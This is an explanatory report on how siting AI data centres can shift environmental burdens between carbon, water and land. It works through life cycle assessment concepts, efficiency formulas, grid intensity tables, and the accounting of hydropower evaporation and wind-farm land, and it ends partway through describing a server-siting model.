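# Burden Shifting Between Carbon, Water and Land in Siting AI Data Centres

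## What burden shifting means and how a data centre's impacts are counted

Data centres are buildings that house computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Most artificial intelligence (AI) models are trained and run in them. The servers use a great deal of electricity, and the power plants that supply it emit greenhouse gases, consume water and occupy land. Many data centres also evaporate water on site to remove heat. These amounts vary a lot with location, which determines which power plants serve the building, how much cooling it needs and which river or aquifer supplies its water.

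Burden shifting means reducing one environmental impact, or the impact at one place or life cycle stage, in a way that raises another. It can happen when an operator tries to cut emissions by choosing a site with low-carbon electricity.

Burdens can shift from one impact to another. An operator that moves from a coal-heavy grid to one powered by hydropower cuts its carbon emissions but may consume more water, because reservoirs lose water to evaporation. Burdens can also shift from one place to another. An operator that replaces evaporative cooling with electric chillers uses less water at the site but more electricity, so power plants elsewhere, perhaps in another river basin, consume more water.

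Burden shifting can also happen between life cycle stages. In *Environmental sustainability of data centres* (2020), the Copenhagen Centre on Energy Efficiency, a research centre with ties to the UN, gives the example of replacing servers more often, which saves electricity during operation but requires more mining and manufacturing. Similarly, wind turbines and solar panels burn no fuel, but making them can cause chemical pollution and use up scarce metals.

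Burden shifting occurs only when a choice that lowers one impact also raises another, so identifying it requires a comparison between options. High carbon and water impacts at a single site are not enough to show it.

### Where the idea comes from

Burden shifting is a concept from life cycle assessment (LCA), a method that adds up the impacts of a product or service from raw materials to disposal, across many impact categories. The first partial LCA studies date from the late 1960s and early 1970s, when energy, pollution and solid waste became public worries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued its first LCA standard in 1997 and three companions by 2000. ISO (2006) replaced all four with ISO 14040, which covers principles, and ISO 14044, which covers requirements. Portail Qualité's *Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal,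 still listed those editions, with later amendments, first among published standards in August 2026.

Two principles in ISO 14040, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces unchanged as *IS/ISO 14040* (2009), address burden shifting. The "life cycle perspective" is an overview of the whole chain, which lets an analyst spot a burden moving from one stage or process to another and possibly avoid the shift. "Comprehensiveness" means covering the natural environment, human health and resources in one study, so that the analyst can see trade-offs among them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also lists detecting unintended shifts, between impacts and between life cycle stages, among the uses of life cycle assessment.

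Neither text names shifting between places, although LCA practitioners commonly cite the export of emissions from one country to another as an example of burden shifting. This gap matters for siting. ISO 14040 lists the "integration of environmental data over space and time" among the reasons why LCA yields potential impacts rather than predictions of actual ones. A method that sums over space is good for catching a burden that moves down a supply chain, but much less good for judging whether the river where that burden falls can sustain it.

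Industrial ecology, the study of how materials and energy flow through economies, uses LCA as one of its main tools, and researchers in the field often call burden shifting "problem shifting". Their best-known example is probably crop-based biofuel. Governments promoted corn ethanol because corn absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows, so burning the ethanol should add less to the atmosphere than burning gasoline. But corn also needs cropland, fertiliser and, in dry regions, irrigation.

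*Replacing Gasoline with Corn Ethanol Results in Significant Environmental Problem-Shifting* (Yang, Bae and colleagues, 2012) compared gasoline with E85, a blend that is mostly ethanol. Earlier comparisons had looked almost only at energy and greenhouse gases. This one covered 12 impacts and accounted for farming differences among 19 corn-growing US states. E85 did not outperform gasoline over the full range of impacts. Yang and colleagues concluded that the US energy law behind the ethanol programme should also cover impacts other than greenhouse gases.

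Ethanol may shift burdens between places too. When one country turns its grain into fuel, farmers elsewhere can clear forest or grassland to replace the missing grain, and the clearing releases carbon. In some models of world farming, this releases more carbon than the fuel saves, in which case the policy raised the emissions it was meant to cut. Data centres are similar in one respect, since the decision-maker counts a benefit at the point of use while the harm falls on land or water that someone else manages.

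### The functional unit, midpoints and endpoints

An LCA under the ISO standards has four phases. The analyst sets the goal and scope, draws up an inventory of everything that flows in and out, converts the inventory into impacts, and interprets the result.

The results depend on the functional unit, the quantity of service to which all impacts are scaled. For a data centre this is often one kilowatt-hour (kWh) used by the servers. That unit is easy to measure, but it does not account for how much work the servers do with the energy, and a new chip may do several times as much per kilowatt-hour as an old one. *BIRDS* (Shi and Ding, 2026), a framework for estimating the harm to biodiversity from running language models, instead uses one completed user request. One example is a single summarisation request on a system that handles 12 requests a second, starts each answer within 2 seconds and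 then produces each token (a word or part of a word) within 150 milliseconds. The unit includes these speed limits because a slower service would not be equivalent.

Midpoint indicators measure a pressure on the environment, such as cubic metres of water used or kilograms of CO2 equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted). Endpoint indicators measure the resulting damage. Shi and Ding convert midpoints to an endpoint by multiplying each one by the ecosystem damage it causes per unit, then adding the results. The total is in species-years, the number of species lost multiplied by the time for which they are lost.

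Endpoints make it possible to compare a gram of carbon dioxide with a litre of water, but they require more modelling and more choices, such as how many years of future damage to include. ISO 14040 states that there is "no scientific basis" for reducing LCA results to a single score, because any weighting rests on value choices. The European Commission's footprint methods accordingly start from 16 separate impact categories, including climate change, water use and land use.

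### How well carbon stands in for everything else

Tracking one indicator is easier than tracking 16. Carbon is the obvious candidate because greenhouse gases are easier to inventory than most pollutants, and scientists broadly agree on how to convert them into warming. But carbon can stand in for the other indicators only if products with a high carbon footprint also tend to have a high footprint in other respects.

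Laurent, Olsen and Hauschild tested this in *Limitations of carbon footprint as indicator of environmental sustainability* (2012). They took life cycle results for 3,953 products, including metals, chemicals, foods, electricity mixes, transport services and infrastructure, and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the products' carbon footprints with their other impact scores. A correlation of 1 means that carbon and the other impact rank the products in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

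Laurent, Olsen and Hauschild (2012) found that products' carbon footprints correlated with every other impact except land use at between 0.7 and 0.8, as Heijungs, Yang and Laurent (2026) recount in *The uncertainty of using carbon footprint as a predictor*. The 2012 paper initially described this as a good correlation, but the results differed by product group. All correlations were above 0.94 for infrastructure, and they fell below 0.7 for energy products. Emissions of toxic substances often did not rise and fall with carbon emissions, and the paper concluded that the carbon footprint is a poor representative of a product's environmental burden.

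Choosing between locations is largely a choice between electricity supplies, and energy is the group where carbon was a worse proxy for other impacts. The sixteen non-carbon impacts in the dataset include land use, whose rank correlation with carbon was only 0.63, but not water consumption. People who doubt carbon as a proxy often turn to the study first, but it contains no direct evidence on how carbon relates to water.

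Fourteen years later, Heijungs, Yang and Laurent returned to the same data and argued that even the original correlations overstated the link between carbon and other impacts. Each data point describes an arbitrary quantity of a product, such as one kilogram of concrete or a thousand. Every impact grows with that quantity, so a wider range of quantities spreads the points along a line and can strengthen the correlation. In a toy example with four products, restating the quantity of one product at either a tenth or ten times its original amount turned a weak correlation into a strong one, though the products themselves had not changed.

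The real data span some 18 orders of magnitude. A straight-line fit between carbon and acidification has a correlation of 0.96, but only because of a few enormous items. For a kilogram of potatoes, a kilogram of aluminium and a passenger-kilometre by train, the fit predicts an acidification score of about 876 each, while their true scores are all below 0.002.

The important measure is the ratio between the two impacts, which does not change with the quantity. Heijungs, Yang and Laurent convert each ratio to an angle and measure how widely the angles scatter. On their scale, 0 means that carbon predicts the other impact perfectly, about 0.10 means that it predicts nothing beyond the sign, and reasonable predictions need a score of roughly 0.001. Of the sixteen impacts, ozone depletion came closest at 0.016, while phosphorus pollution of water scored 0.200. Even infrastructure, the group with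 the excellent correlations, missed the threshold by a factor of 50 in the case they examined.

That threshold is somewhat questionable. Heijungs, Yang and Laurent call it heuristic, and the angle changes if one of the two impacts is expressed in different units, so the score depends partly on the choice of units. Their measurements of prediction error are easier to trust. When they used carbon to predict acidification with a logarithmic fit, the better of their methods, the predictions for only 11.6% of products were within 10% of the true value, and those for 50.9% were within 50%. For the German electricity mix, the prediction was more than three times too high.

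*Environmental ranking of European industrial facilities by toxicity and global warming potentials* (Erhart and Erhart, 2023) also reports correlations of only 0.25 to 0.42 among the facilities' global warming, human toxicity and ecotoxicity potentials. In the sewerage sector, the correlation between global warming and ecotoxicity potentials was slightly negative.

Heijungs, Yang and Laurent quote earlier work in which resource footprints accounted for over 90% of the variation in environmental damage. Those footprints covered fossil energy, raw materials, land and water, so if anything the finding supports using a short list of indicators rather than carbon alone.

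### Three formulas for a kilowatt-hour of computing

The impacts usually counted for an operating data centre are carbon, water and land. The industry uses two ratios to measure electricity and water use at the site. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility electricity divided by the electricity used by computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would reach the computing equipment; at 1.3, cooling and power losses take another 0.3 kWh for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour used by computing equipment.

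The rest comes from the grid. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Water intensity is the water consumed at power plants and reservoirs per kilowatt-hour generated, and land intensity is the land occupied by generation and fuel supply per unit of electricity. An analyst gets each of them for a whole grid by multiplying the share of every power source in the mix by that source's own value, then adding up. (The values differ greatly from source to source, and from study to study.)

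With these pieces, Attenni, Moawad and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land Use Footprints*, write the impacts of one kilowatt-hour of computing as follows:

- carbon = carbon intensity × PUE
- water = WUE + water intensity × PUE
- land = on-site land per kWh + land intensity × PUE

PUE multiplies only the grid terms because the site has to buy PUE kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour its servers use. WUE and on-site land are already measured per kilowatt-hour of computing. In the water formula, WUE is the direct water used at the data centre, and the other term is the indirect water consumed in generating its electricity.

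Two hypothetical sites show how a cut in carbon emissions can hide a rise in water consumption. The first is on a gas-heavy grid with a carbon intensity of 400 grams and a water intensity of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour. Its PUE is 1.3 and its WUE is 0.2, so each kilowatt-hour of computing causes 520 grams of emissions and consumes 1.5 litres of water. The second is on a hydropower grid with intensities of 30 grams and 6 litres. Its building is more efficient, with a PUE of 1.1 and a WUE of 0.1, so each kilowatt-hour of computing causes 33 grams of emissions and consumes 6.7 litres. An operator who moved from the first site to the second and published only carbon, PUE and WUE would report improvements in all three, although total water consumption per kilowatt-hour of computing had more than quadrupled.

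The same arithmetic applies to cooling. Suppose evaporative cooling lowers PUE from 1.30 to 1.15. That saves 0.15 kWh for each kWh the IT equipment uses, which avoids 0.3 litres of water use at power plants on a grid with a water intensity of 2 litres per kWh. If the cooling towers evaporate an extra litre per kWh of IT energy, total water use rises by 0.7 litres while carbon emissions fall. On a grid with a water intensity of 6 litres per kWh, the same change nearly breaks even on water. Evaporating more water on site lowers total water use only when the rise in WUE is smaller than the fall in PUE multiplied by the grid's water intensity.

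Water use can be counted as withdrawal, which is the water taken from a source, or as consumption, which is the part not returned to that source. A power plant that pumps river water through its condensers once and sends it back withdraws an enormous volume but consumes little. Analysts have published intensity factors of both kinds, and mixing them in one comparison can create a false burden shift or hide a real one. Water shortage is usually judged by consumption, but that measure leaves out other harms, such as the heat in returned water, which can damage river life.

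On-site land is the least precisely defined of the terms. Attenni and colleagues define it as the area of the data centre's property divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and note that, as far as they know, nobody has standardised the metric or used it before. The energy has to be counted over a set period, normally a year, because a longer period gives a smaller figure for the same plot. A 10-hectare site whose computing equipment uses one terawatt-hour a year has a figure of 10 hectares per terawatt-hour.

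The inputs are also rough. For Microsoft's Azure cloud, Attenni and colleagues took site areas from online reports, which gave 1.3 million square metres in Sweden and about 38,000 in Iowa. This more than thirtyfold gap is probably due largely to differences in what each report counted as the site. For Amazon's cloud, they divided the company's total data centre area by its number of "availability zones" (clusters of data centres), so every zone is assigned the same area regardless of location. Such figures are enough to calculate the term in the formula but are of little use for comparing locations.

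The formulas also cover only operation. Attenni and colleagues leave out the emissions from making servers and buildings, so their results cannot show a shift between life cycle stages. The Copenhagen Centre criticises PUE and WUE for the same omission, and adds that on a grid with almost no fossil power, such as Norway's or Iceland's, the stages before and after operation may make up a very different share of the total.

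### Which power plants to count

The formulas above use average factors, which describe all generation on a grid. Marginal factors describe the plants that respond to added demand, and these can be very different from the grid's overall mix.

In a region that gets most of its power from dams already running at their limit, average electricity is low in carbon and high in water use. If a new data centre connects and the grid operator meets the extra load by running a gas plant for longer, the marginal electricity is high in carbon and fairly low in water use. Siting the data centre there therefore cuts carbon at the expense of water when counted with average factors, but may do the reverse when counted with marginal factors.

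LCA has long had its own version of this dispute. Attributional LCA assigns a product its share of the existing system, while consequential LCA estimates what changes as a result of a decision. Finnveden, Hauschild and colleagues (2009) gave the distinction special attention in their review of LCA methods. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* takes the strict position that attributional studies do not apply to comparisons between alternatives. Siting is such a comparison, so on this view marginal factors are the right ones.

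Average factors are much easier to obtain than marginal ones. The marginal plant changes by the hour, and over the years a large new load also affects which plants investors build, so a marginal factor is always partly a forecast. Many practitioners compare alternatives using averages, which is reasonable as long as everyone remembers that the result is a share of the existing system's impacts, not the effect of adding the data centre.

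### Why a litre is not like a gram

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Virginia warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Sweden. Emissions from different places can therefore be added together without adjusting for location. For the same reason, an operator can in principle offset a tonne emitted in one country by preventing a tonne in another.

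Unlike the effect of carbon emissions, the effect of water use depends on where and when it happens. A litre evaporated in a wet catchment may have little effect, while the same litre in a dry one leaves less for irrigation, a town's supply or a stream in late summer. Saving water in one basin does not help another, and a river with plenty to spare in spring may have none in August. The effects of land use are also local, and building on a hectare of wetland has very different consequences from building on a hectare of old car park. Location matters even for the air pollutants that power plants emit along with carbon dioxide. Heijungs, Yang and Laurent point out that sulphur oxides have markedly different effects over forests and over the sea.

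This makes place-to-place shifting hard to see in carbon accounts. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Sustainability Analysis of Data Centers* (2025), Paige Wesselink of the Sierra Club, a US environmental group, observed that a company can claim net-zero status by buying carbon offsets outside the region where its local impacts occur. If the offsets are sound, they compensate for the company's contribution to warming, but they do not reduce the effects on people who share an aquifer or a skyline with the data centre.

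It also exposes a flaw in the water formula. The formula adds direct litres, drawn near the building, to indirect litres, which power plants may consume hundreds of kilometres away in a different basin. The total is correct as a volume, but to measure harm, an analyst would need to multiply each litre by a factor for how scarce water is where and when it is consumed. This requires knowing which plants supplied the power and which rivers cool them.

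## Accounting studies of carbon, water and land per unit of electricity

The formulas in the previous section require a carbon, water and land intensity for each grid, and accounting studies are the easiest way to get them. An analyst works out each intensity from a lookup table of power sources and multiplies it by the electricity that data centres use. This takes no model of the power system or the river basin, so a small team can cover the whole world. But the results are only as accurate as the figures in the table, and researchers disagree about what the water and land figures should include.

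### How national grids compare

The broadest such study for AI is *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), from the United Nations University's Institute for Water, Environment and Health in Canada. It compares the carbon, water and land footprints of electricity in the world's 20 largest data centre hubs, which are mostly whole countries. It covers only electricity generation, leaving out the water that cooling towers evaporate on site and the land under the buildings.

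They estimate that data centres worldwide used 448 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, a terawatt-hour being a billion kilowatt-hours. They put the footprint of that electricity at 189 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about 4.5 trillion litres of water and 6,900 square kilometres of land. Dividing by the electricity gives world averages of about 420 grams and 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, and 1,540 hectares per terawatt-hour. Four of the hubs compare with those averages as follows:

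| Grid | Carbon | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77% below | 191% above | nearly triple |
| Sweden | about 90% below | about 110% above | two to four times |
| United States | 18% below | 43–66% below | a fraction |
| Hong Kong | 43% above | 43–66% below | a fraction |

Switzerland's carbon and water intensities are similar to Sweden's. The United Kingdom's land intensity is more than four times the average. Germany's and Italy's are two to four times the average, and their carbon intensities are only 24% and 32% below average.

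Moving a load from the average US grid to the average Swedish one cuts carbon per kilowatt-hour by nearly 90% but raises water consumption to at least 3.7 times its former level. In UNRIC's press release *UN Scientists* (2026), Aczel said the team was most surprised by how often the choices that look best on carbon turn out worse for water or land.

Low-carbon grids often use more water or land, but not always. The US grid is below average on all three indicators. France's grid is as low in carbon as Sweden's, mainly because of nuclear power, and is not among the hubs that Aczel and colleagues single out for high water or land use. The trade-off comes from particular power sources, chiefly hydropower, bioenergy and onshore wind, and a grid can be low in carbon while using little of them.

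The world totals deserve less weight than the national comparisons. Aczel and colleagues multiply all 448 terawatt-hours by the world average water intensity, although they count nearly half of the world's data centres in the United States. If half of the electricity had the US water intensity and the rest had the world average, the total would fall from 4.5 trillion litres to between 3 and 3.5 trillion. This estimate is rough, because nearly half of the data centres may not use half of the electricity. Their 2030 figure of 9.3 trillion litres for 945 terawatt-hours is again about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, so they assume that the world's mix of power plants will not change.

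National averages also hide differences within countries. Quebec gets almost all its electricity from hydropower and Alberta gets most of its from gas, so the Canadian average is a poor estimate for a site in either province. These factors are average rather than marginal, so they do not show how much carbon, water and land use a large new load would add.

### The figures behind a grid average

Every grid average starts from a table of power sources. Attenni and colleagues publish theirs in full. Sorted from the lowest carbon intensity to the highest, the figures are:

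| Source | Carbon (g CO2e/kWh) | Water (L/kWh) | Land (ha/TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 11.5 | 0 | 6,065 |
| Nuclear | 12 | 1.957 | 7.1 |
| Hydropower | 24 | 17 | 650 |
| Geothermal | 38 | 5.827 | 45 |
| Solar | 38.67 | 1.385 | 1,650 |
| Biomass | 485 | 1.145 | 29,065 |
| Gas | 490 | 1.099 | 1,155 |
| Oil | 720 | 3.776 (assumed) | 1,155 (assumed) |
| Coal | 820 | 1.8 | 1,000 |

The carbon column gives life cycle medians from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), except for the oil figure. The water column gives estimates that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) gathered from the literature, changing only their units. NREL's *Operational Water Consumption and Withdrawal Factors for Electricity Generating Technologies* offers these estimates for analyses where reliable data on individual plants do not exist. The land column comes from *Land-use intensity of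 electricity production and tomorrow's energy landscape* (Lovering, Swain and colleagues, 2022), a survey of real power plants.

Where a source listed several values for one kind of power, Attenni and colleagues averaged the medians. Their water figure for solar therefore mixes photovoltaic panels, which need only about 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour for washing, with solar thermal plants, many of which need cooling water. They found no water figure for oil, so they used the mean for the other kinds of power. Hydropower's 17 litres per kilowatt-hour roughly doubles that mean.

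Two invented grids show how the table works. Grid A generates 45% of its electricity from hydropower, 30% from nuclear and 25% from wind, a mix close to Sweden's. Grid B generates 60% from gas, 20% from coal and 20% from nuclear.

- Carbon in Grid A: 0.45 × 24 + 0.30 × 12 + 0.25 × 11.5 = 17 grams
- Carbon in Grid B: 0.60 × 490 + 0.20 × 820 + 0.20 × 12 = 460 grams
- Water in Grid A: 0.45 × 17 + 0.30 × 1.957 + 0.25 × 0 = 8.2 litres
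- Water in Grid B: 0.60 × 1.099 + 0.20 × 1.8 + 0.20 × 1.957 = 1.4 litres
- Land in Grid A: 0.45 × 650 + 0.30 × 7.1 + 0.25 × 6,065 = 1,811 hectares per terawatt-hour
- Land in Grid B: 0.60 × 1,155 + 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.20 × 7.1 = 894 hectares per terawatt-hour

On these figures, a data centre that uses one terawatt-hour a year shifts its burden from carbon to water and land by moving from Grid B to Grid A. It avoids about 443,000 tonnes of emissions but consumes 6.8 billion more litres of water and accounts for another 917 hectares of land.

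No reasonable choice of carbon factors would change the carbon ranking, since the two grids' carbon figures differ by a factor of 27. The water and land results are more sensitive to the factors chosen. Hydropower accounts for 93% of Grid A's water use and wind for 84% of its land use, so almost the whole shift depends on two values in the table, 17 for hydropower's water use and 6,065 for wind's land use.

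Such cells are well worth checking, because published tables can differ even on the direction of a shift. On Aczel and colleagues' averages, switching from coal to bioenergy cuts carbon by 72% but raises water use more than 30-fold and land use 100-fold. In Attenni's table, the same switch cuts carbon by only 41%, raises land use 29-fold and reduces water consumption by 36%.

The carbon gap comes from Attenni's figure of 485 grams, the average of the IPCC medians for plants that burn only biomass (230) and coal plants that burn some biomass alongside the coal (740). Using 230 instead reproduces the 72% cut exactly.

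The water figures probably differ because they have different scopes. An NREL factor covers water that a power plant consumes while running, but a 30-fold increase over coal makes sense only if the count includes the water that energy crops take up and release as they grow. Either scope is defensible, but anyone who combines one team's water figures with another's is comparing a power plant's water use with a plantation's.

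### How much of a reservoir's evaporation belongs to hydropower

Hydropower turbines return their water to the river, so the 17 litres is water that evaporates year-round from the broad surface of the reservoir behind the dam. If analysts attributed none of that evaporation to hydropower, Grid A's water intensity would drop from 8.2 litres to 0.6, and Grid B's would be more than twice as high as Grid A's. Grid B has the higher water intensity whenever hydropower's factor is below about 1.8 litres, roughly a ninth of the figure in the table.

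In *Analysis of Water Consumption Associated with Hydroelectric Power Generation*, Lampert, Lee and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory revise an earlier national estimate for US hydropower reservoirs. Torcellini and colleagues (2003) had divided all the evaporation from those reservoirs by the electricity generated and arrived at 18.27 US gallons (69 litres) per kilowatt-hour. Lampert and colleagues subtract the water the land lost to the air before the dams existed and assign part of the evaporation to the reservoirs' other uses, which lowers the estimate to 9.85 gallons (37 litres). A later study of 143 large multipurpose US reservoirs, *The implications of future climate change on the blue water footprint*, used satellite measurements of reservoir area and found an average of 26 litres per kilowatt-hour for 1985–2014.

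| Way of counting hydropower's water | Litres per kWh of hydropower | Grid A, litres per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| No evaporation charged | 0 | 0.6 |
| Factor in Attenni's table | 17 | 8.2 |
| Average of 143 large US reservoirs | 26 | 12.4 |
| Lampert and colleagues, after both corrections | 37 | 17.4 |
| Torcellini and colleagues, all evaporation | 69 | 31.7 |

Grid B stays at 1.4 litres throughout. Aczel and colleagues report about 21 litres for Sweden. If Sweden's mix is like Grid A's, that figure implies a hydropower factor of around 45 litres, towards the upper end of the table, which helps to explain why their water totals are so high.

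The first correction, subtracting what the land would have lost anyway, matters far more in some climates than in others. Lampert and colleagues estimate that a lake in Arizona loses 231 centimetres of water a year and that the land under it would have lost 31 without the lake, so the net loss is 200. In Washington state the figures are 76 and 59, and the net loss is 17. In Maine, plants and soil would have released more water than the lake does, so the net loss is zero.

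Sweden, like Maine, is cool and fairly wet. Attenni and colleagues apply their US-derived median to Swedish dams. If Swedish reservoirs behave like Maine's, most of the extra water attributed to siting a data centre in Sweden is an artefact of counting gross evaporation.

Dividing a reservoir's water loss among its uses is harder, because no physical measurement shows how much each use is responsible for. Many hydropower dams also store water for irrigation and towns, hold back floods or keep rivers navigable. Lampert and colleagues found that multipurpose reservoirs lose 22.7 gallons (86 litres) per kilowatt-hour, against 10.2 gallons (39 litres) for reservoirs that serve hydropower alone. They assumed that hydropower is responsible for 10.2 gallons in both cases and assigned the rest to the other purposes.

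The alternative is to divide the evaporated water among a reservoir's uses according to their economic value. Lampert and colleagues cite a 2008 study of Lake Powell, on the Colorado River, that assigned 55% of the water to electricity, 24% to recreation, 19% to farming and 2% to town supplies. A drawback is that hydropower's share rises with the price of electricity, even if the lake has not changed.

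The effect of applying both corrections to the table's 17 litres depends heavily on location. With Arizona's net share of evaporation and Lake Powell's 55%, hydropower's figure falls to 8.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, and Grid A consumes 4.2 litres, three times as much as Grid B. With Washington's net share instead, hydropower's figure falls to 2.1 litres, and the two grids are nearly level at 1.5 and 1.4. These numbers are only illustrative because they combine data from different places, but they suggest that hydropower's extra water consumption remains after these corrections in deserts, where it does the most harm, and largely disappears in cool, wet regions.

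Some water researchers reject the subtraction. Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), whose argument appears in *Considering Hydrological Change in Reservoir Planning and Management*, define a water footprint as the water consumption associated with a human purpose, so they attribute all the evaporation to the purpose of the reservoir. The disagreement is about which question to answer. Gross evaporation measures how much water a purpose takes up, while net evaporation measures how much the dam reduces downstream flow, which is closer to what a person choosing between sites wants to know.

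A further objection is that the reservoir already exists. Its evaporation depends on its surface area and the weather, and a new data centre using the dam's electricity changes neither unless it leads someone to build another dam or hold the water at a different level. On this reasoning, the data centre adds almost no water use, and Grid A does better on water as well as carbon.

The same reasoning also rules out the carbon saving, because a dam already running at its limit generates no extra hydropower for the new load. An operator can either count its share of the dam's output, including both the low carbon and the evaporation, or count only what changes, which includes neither. Combining the carbon figure from the first method with the water figure from the second is a mistake that makes hydropower-rich sites look better than they are.

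A single factor for all hydropower also hides an enormous spread between dams. In the data that Lampert and colleagues compiled, the Poe plant in California has a reservoir of 53 acres and generates about 530 million kilowatt-hours a year, which works out at about 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The Foote dam in Michigan has 1,800 acres and generates 25 million, which works out at 94 litres. Net evaporation per square metre is four times higher in California, yet the Michigan dam consumes nearly 180 times as much water for the same electricity, because its reservoir is so large for its output. (Small plants like Poe can owe their steady flow to bigger reservoirs upstream, whose evaporation sits in another plant's account.)

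Run-of-river plants, which use the flow of a river without an artificial lake, count as zero. Lampert and colleagues list 14 of them, and one plant at Niagara produces 90% of their combined electricity. The list also includes any plant for which the federal database of dams gives no reservoir area. This is presumably why it includes J. Strom Thurmond, a dam on the Georgia–South Carolina border with one of the largest reservoirs in the region.

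### Whether a wind farm includes the space between its turbines

Lovering and colleagues measured the land used by 57 wind farms, drawn at random from US farms of more than 20 megawatts. They traced two areas for each farm on satellite images and divided each area by a year's output. The turbine pads and access roads covered a median of 130 hectares per terawatt-hour, and the whole area inside the farm's perimeter came to 12,000 hectares per terawatt-hour.

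The figure of 6,065 in Attenni's table is the average of two land figures for the same wind farms, each using a different definition of the land occupied, so it matches neither definition. The table's gas figure, 1,155, is also a midpoint. Lovering and colleagues give 410 hectares for well pads, roads and pipelines, and 1,900 for the entire gas field.

Counting only the ground that turbines cover lowers Grid A's land use from 1,811 hectares per terawatt-hour to 327, well below Grid B's 894, which reverses the land ranking. But the comparison is uneven unless the same narrow definition applies to gas. That lowers Grid B to 447, so Grid A still uses less land, but by a smaller margin. With the wide definition for both, Grid A needs 3,295 hectares and Grid B 1,341.

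An independent estimate supports both wind figures. Trainor, McDonald and Fargione (2016), in *Energy Sprawl Is the Largest Driver of Land Use Change*, put wind at 131 hectares per terawatt-hour for its direct footprint and 12,692 for its effect on the wider landscape. So the measurements are fairly reliable, and the dispute is over which to use.

The appropriate measure of wind power's land use depends on the harm being studied. Farmers can plough and graze between turbines, and Lovering and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of US wind shares its land with crops or pasture. The narrow figure, which counts only the ground that turbines and roads cover, is therefore about right for food production. It is too small for wildlife, because turbines and roads also break up habitat and disturb animals beyond that ground. No single land total works for both purposes, and averaging the two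 definitions would not solve the problem. Analysts could report both figures by adding one column.

### Medians, means and the size of reservoirs

The choice of hydropower land factor changes Grid A's total at least as much as the choice of wind factor. Attenni's table uses 650 hectares per terawatt-hour, the median of the 952 hydropower dams in Lovering's survey. Their mean is 15,000, because a few reservoirs flood large, shallow basins for little electricity. The sample ranges from less than 1 hectare per terawatt-hour to more than a million.

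Lovering and colleagues advise using means when adding up land over many plants, since a median leaves out the effect of the few very large reservoirs. Following that advice for every source changes the result again:

| Land factors | Grid A (ha/TWh) | Grid B (ha/TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Attenni's table | 1,811 | 894 |
| Medians, ground covered only | 327 | 447 |
| Medians, whole wind farm and gas field | 3,295 | 1,341 |
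| Means, ground covered only | 6,797 | 469 |

Even with the most favourable treatment of wind, Grid A now uses more than 14 times as much land as Grid B, and reservoirs make up nearly all of it.

The 15,000 is probably too high for this purpose because it is a plain average over dams, in which a small plant with a huge lake counts as much as a giant one. Multiplying a country's total hydropower by a factor requires an average weighted by generation, which is total reservoir area divided by total electricity. Trainor and colleagues' central figure for US hydropower is much lower, at 1,686 hectares. With that figure and the narrow definition of wind's land use, Grid A takes 793 hectares and Grid B takes 447. The two grids tie when hydropower's factor is about 920, which is above the median but below all the higher estimates.

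*Spatial energy density of large-scale electricity generation from power sources worldwide*, a survey of 870 power sources, seems to contradict this. It ranks hydropower as the most compact renewable source, but finds that it also has the widest spread of any source. Part of the difference probably arises because the survey averages electricity per area, whereas Lovering and colleagues average area per unit of electricity. For example, if two dams each generate one terawatt-hour a year, one with a lake of 100 hectares and the other with a lake of 10,000, averaging the areas gives 5,050 hectares per terawatt-hour, which is the right figure for the pair. Averaging the outputs per square kilometre gives 0.505 terawatt-hours, equivalent to 198 hectares per terawatt-hour, because the compact dam accounts for nearly all of that average.

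Biomass has the widest range of all. Lovering and colleagues found a median of 130 hectares per terawatt-hour for plants that burn waste and residues, assuming that residues need no land of their own, and 58,000 for plants that burn wood grown for the purpose. *Energy Sprawl or Energy Efficiency* (McDonald, Fargione and colleagues, 2009) gives a similar range for energy crops, 43,300 to 65,400. Attenni's 29,065 is again the midpoint of Lovering's two medians.

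The land factor for biomass matters most for the British result because biomass supplies roughly an eighth of the UK's electricity. At Attenni's factor, biomass adds about 3,600 hectares per terawatt-hour to the British average, more than twice the world average that Aczel and colleagues use for all sources. If the fuel is all residue, it adds 16 hectares. The country's largest biomass plant, Drax, burns wood pellets that come mostly from North America, so any forest involved is mostly across the Atlantic from a data centre in London.

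## Siting models that place AI servers by carbon, water or cost

Siting models estimate how much the choice of location matters for future servers, using the same kinds of factors that accounting studies apply to existing grids. The modeller forecasts how many servers a country or the world will add, spreads them over a map according to a rule, such as filling the grids with the lowest carbon intensity first, and adds up the emissions and water use. The modeller then changes the rule and compares the totals.

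Before the boom in generative AI, Siddik, Shehabi and Marston (2021) tested data centre locations that would minimise one or more environmental footprints in *The environmental footprint of data centers in the United States*. According to the Earth science magazine Eos, they found that US data centres take a disproportionate share of their water from water-stressed regions. Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis for AI servers in the United States from 2024 to 2030 in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*.

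### From chip packaging to litres of water

The model used by Xiao and colleagues has six steps:

1. Count the servers. The best AI chips need a packaging process that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, almost entirely controls, so its capacity limits how many servers manufacturers can build. Xiao and colleagues multiply the forecast capacity by the share that goes to AI servers (54.3% from 2025 onwards) and by the chips each wafer yields, then divide by eight, the usual number of chips per server. They assume that 53% of the servers go to the United States.
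2. Estimate their electricity use. Power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation. Idle power is 23% of a server's rated power and maximum power is 88%. Utilisation is 72% for training models and 25% for running them.
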